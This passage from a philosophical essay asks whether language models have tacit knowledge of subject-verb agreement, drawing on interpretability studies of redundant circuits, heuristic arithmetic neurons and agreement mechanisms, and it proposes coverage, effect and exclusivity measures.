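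Wang and colleagues then disabled all three name movers by replacing the heads' outputs with average values. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They examined the eight heads that now contributed most. Four had already closely resembled name movers, but the other four normally behaved differently, and two of those attended equally to both names.

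Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts and disabled one layer at a time. When they disabled an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the support that the likeliest word had lost. Another attention layer contributed more, and later layers that normally make the likeliest word less probable did so less. McGrath and colleagues warn that a part may be important even if removing it has little effect.

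This can happen in a small invented network that chooses between "is" and "are" by adding signals from two pathways, A and B. The network produces "are" if the total is positive, produces "is" if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. In the parallel version, each pathway sends 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one. In the backup version, A sends 4 after a plural subject and −4 after a singular one, and B sends these signals only when A sends nothing. The table gives the total after "the keys to the cabinet" and the accuracy over all sentences.

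| Removed | Parallel: total | Backup: total | Accuracy of either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| A | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| B | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% |

An experimenter who removes A, restores it and then removes B will see perfect accuracy both times, and may wrongly report that neither pathway is involved in agreement. Measuring the total would reveal the parallel version, because removing either pathway halves it, but not the backup version. An interchange intervention would reveal the backup version. If we give A the value it has for "the key to the cabinet", A sends −4, B stays inactive, and the verb changes to "is".

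Removing two parts at once also works here, but it takes a lot of computation in real models. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Even then, a mechanism with two backups would keep working no matter which pair was removed.

Redundancy of this kind is no reason to deny that a network has tacit knowledge. In the parallel version, A and B both help explain the verb after every subject, so the network has two causal common factors where Davies requires only one. In the backup version, A is the common factor, and B explains only what would happen if A failed.

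### Many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports an arrangement that is harder to reconcile with the causal test. When Llama-3-8B completes a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", about 200 neurons in each of its sixteen later layers are enough to produce the answer, and most of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more probable. Others respond to a property of one of the two numbers, such as whether it is even. No single neuron calculates 158, but their combined contributions favour it.

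An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one such pattern, and Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". When they removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29% on the sums to which the heuristic applied, and generally by less on other sums. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. These models read a number like 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

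Heuristics could produce agreement in the same way. Suppose a network chooses the verb form by a weighted vote among three cues. The first noun in the sentence has a weight of two, the noun nearest the verb has a weight of one, and the first noun after a comma has a weight of four.

| Opening | First noun | Nearest noun | First noun after a comma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key to the cabinets | is (2) | are (1) | – | is |
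| according to the neighbours, the key | are (2) | is (1) | is (4) | is |
| according to the neighbours, the key to the cabinets | are (2) | are (1) | is (4) | is |
| the key, according to the neighbours, | is (2) | are (1) | are (4) | are |

The network chooses the correct verb for the first three openings, but no single cue favors it in all three. The step that counts how many cues favor each verb runs in all three, but it also runs in the last opening, where the network chooses the wrong verb. That step therefore doesn't explain why the network gets the others right. The network would still do well on nonsense sentences, because its cues work for any noun.

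### Redundancy in agreement

These studies concern names, facts and sums rather than grammar, so they show only what networks can be like. The amount of redundancy also differs between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines the heads that make models favor an expected answer over what a picture shows when they answer questions about it. In one model, 85.5% of the answers that changed when researchers removed all 21 heads in a group did not change when they removed any one of the heads alone. In another model, the figure was 35.3%.

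Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, searched the layers of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium for sets of neurons whose output separates singular subjects from plural ones. In GPT-2 Small, removing such a set from the attention part of layer 6 made subject-verb agreement much worse, even with two other nouns in the sentence. Removing equally many random neurons did no harm. They found no set that played this role in GPT-2 Medium. Finlayson and colleagues had already found neurons in that model that influence the verb, so redundancy is a natural explanation, but the search may also have missed the mechanism. Lepori and colleagues say that their method can't show that a network lacks a computation.

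*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* gives clearer evidence of a second route. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, one attention head in layer 13 carries most of the information about the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. A head in layer 15 carries a weaker version of the same signal.

The main route also moved during training. At step 2,000 it ran almost entirely through two heads in layer 15, but by step 18,000 of 143,000 the head in layer 13 had become the most important. Neurons that had fed the old route gradually came to feed the new one. The model's accuracy changed little, from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end. None of the models in the study, which included ten smaller ones, had the same three leading heads at both of these points. A network can therefore keep following roughly the same rule while the parts responsible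 change, and this wouldn't show in the verbs it chooses.

The older recurrent networks seem less redundant. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes single-unit ablations in 20 of them, the network that Gulordava and colleagues trained and 19 others of the same design. Every network had at least one unit whose removal significantly lowered accuracy on singular subjects with plural attractors, and at least one whose removal did so on plural subjects with singular attractors.

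### Three verdicts

None of these networks fits the subject rule perfectly. We could say one of three things about a network like this:

- It has no tacit knowledge of the rule.
- It has approximate tacit knowledge of the rule.
- It has exact tacit knowledge of a different and messier set of rules.

Denying that the Pythia model has any tacit knowledge is consistent, but it puts the model in the same class as a speaker who has memorised a list. It may also mean denying tacit knowledge to people, since nobody has shown that human speakers use one mechanism for every subject. Saying that the model approximately has tacit knowledge fits Davies's remark that such attributions are at best approximately true, and Smolensky's comparison of rules to Newtonian mechanics. This claim is not very informative until somebody specifies how good the approximation is.

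The messier rules can seem the most accurate. In the voting network, these rules are the three cues, each with its number of votes. Each cue is a single state that affects the total in every sentence the cue covers, so the network passes the causal test for these rules exactly.

The difficulty is that we wrote these rules after looking inside the network. Evans and Davies answered Quine by asking which of the existing theories matched the causal structure behind the speaker's competence. If we can keep rewriting a theory until it matches, the test no longer excludes anything. A speaker who has memorised a list has exact tacit knowledge of the list, and a complete description of a network's weights will match that network better than any grammar.

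There may also be several messy theories that match equally well. Take only the cues for the first and nearest noun. Let *x* be 1 if the first noun is plural and −1 if it is singular, and let *y* be the same for the nearest noun. The network chooses "are" when 2*x* + *y* is positive. But

2*x* + *y* = 1.5(*x* + *y*) + 0.5(*x* − *y*)

The right-hand side describes different rules. One adds three votes when the two nouns have the same number, and the other adds one vote for the first noun's number when their numbers differ. Both theories give the same total for every sentence.

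Storing *x* and *y* in separate units would favour the original cues. But in a distributed code, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* are directions in activation space just as *x* and *y* are. If later weights respond only to the total, swapping values along any of these directions will have the effect that both theories predict. How earlier layers calculate *x* and *y* might favour one theory, but it might not. This reopens Quine's challenge, which Evans and Davies answered by using causes to decide between equivalent theories, because here the causes may fit both sets of rules.

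Some messy rules may be impossible to state. Budding distinguishes a strong sense of tacit knowledge, in which structures guide a system's behaviour but nobody could describe what they mean, even in principle. It is hard to see which rules such a system would know.

Under the messier rules, nothing the network produces would count as a mistake, either. Even "The key, according to the neighbours, are" follows the voting network's rules exactly. It seems better to keep the linguist's rule, which we can state before examining the network, and measure how far the network falls short of it.

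### Grading the fit

A single score would hide important differences. One mechanism might do a fifth of the work in every sentence, and another might do all the work in a fifth of them. It would be more informative to report three measures:

- Coverage: the share of sentences in which the mechanism is at work.
- Effect: the share of the preference for the right verb that the mechanism carries in those sentences.
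- Exclusivity: how far the mechanism serves only this rule.

The Pythia study provides figures for effect. The researchers reduced the agreement mechanism to 18 neurons and the main head, and measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verbs. For sentences like "the key to the cabinet is", this preference was 3.48. It fell to 0.76 when they replaced the circuit's activations with average values, so the share that depended on the circuit was

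(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 78%

Giving the circuit its values for the opposite subject lowered the preference from 3.48 to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have lowered it to −3.48, so the circuit produced about 83% of the full change (5.77 of 6.96).

They repeated the averaging test on other kinds of sentence. The share was 86% and 76% for two types of relative clause, 73% for 80 examples from Wikipedia, and 67% when nothing separated the subject from the verb. But the circuit failed when they added an adverb. We could measure the circuit's coverage by counting the sentences in which it carries, say, more than half of the effect. We would have to measure redundant parts as a group, because removing either A or B alone from the invented network doesn't affect its accuracy.

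For exclusivity, we could use

exclusivity = 1 − (average loss on other abilities) / (loss on the rule)

If removing a mechanism lowers accuracy on agreement by 40 points and on other tasks by an average of 4, its exclusivity is 0.9. Low exclusivity could mean that the mechanism has a more general function, such as helping to predict verbs of any kind. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* gives a reason to check for this. Changing the subject can alter the probability of a verb form even when the old and new subjects take the same verb form, so the researchers don't assume that the heads they found always encode agreement.

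The figure could also be low because we have described the rule too narrowly. In GPT-2 Small, attention in layer 6 matters for choosing "themselves" as well as for choosing verbs. If one mechanism does both, its rule may be about a noun's number in general.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measured something close to coverage. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers. Its early layers stored the numbers separately and its last layer held their sum, but in the layers between, no single hypothesis about partial sums fitted every input. They therefore applied different causal models to different inputs. Inputs that fitted none of these went to a trivial model, which is always accurate but makes no claim about the intermediate steps. The strength of an account is the share of inputs that it doesn't leave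 to the trivial model.

In another task, the network judged 64 logical expressions. When Pîslar and colleagues required every interchange intervention to succeed, single causal models covered at most half of the expressions, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% to succeed, both single and combined models covered all the expressions. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the required success rate.

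This is more informative than an average score. Pîslar and colleagues point out that a 70% success rate could belong to a mostly correct account or a completely misleading one. But their method has the same problem as messier rules, because it assigns inputs to whichever model fits them without having to specify what those inputs have in common. That is less of a problem with 64 expressions, since they could test them all. A combined account of agreement would have to specify in advance which sentences each mechanism handles, and then succeed on new sentences.

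### Attraction errors in people

People don't fit the subject rule perfectly either. The speakers in Bock and Miller's experiments sometimes continued "the key to the cabinets" with "are", but few people would conclude that they lack the rule. Chomsky would call these failures of performance. It would be unfair to allow this explanation for people and rule it out for networks.

The fully trained Pythia model made mistakes only with attractors, and the researchers suggest that it may be subject to the same kind of attraction as people. This similarity is weak evidence that the model has the subject rule, since a learner that follows the nearest noun also makes mistakes only with attractors. We credit people with the rule on other grounds, such as that they usually get the verb right despite an attractor and can often notice and correct a slip. A chatbot can also correct itself, but it may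 be drawing on what it has read about grammar.

We need some way to tell slips from ignorance, or the distinction could excuse any failure. A network's mistake should count as a failure of performance only if:

- The network has a state that tracks the subject's number and normally determines the verb.
- That state is correct even when the verb is wrong.
- Something else that we can identify interferes, and removing it restores the right verb.

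The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied meets at least part of this standard, because its two number units usually encoded the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb form. The units that tracked the most recent noun could have interfered, which an experimenter could test by silencing them in the sentences that the network gets wrong.

Models are slightly less accurate at agreement when a relative clause lacks "that", as in "the skater the officers love". Finlayson and colleagues found that the models still appear to use the same mechanism whether or not "that" is present.

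The voting network doesn't meet the standard. When it continues "the key, according to the neighbours," with "are", its first-noun cue favours "is". But the same cue favours "are" after "according to the neighbours, the key", so it doesn't track the subject. If we could pick a different cue for each mistake, we could excuse them all. The small models that Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on text without intervening noun phrases probably fail too, since they may have no correct state for anything to interfere with.
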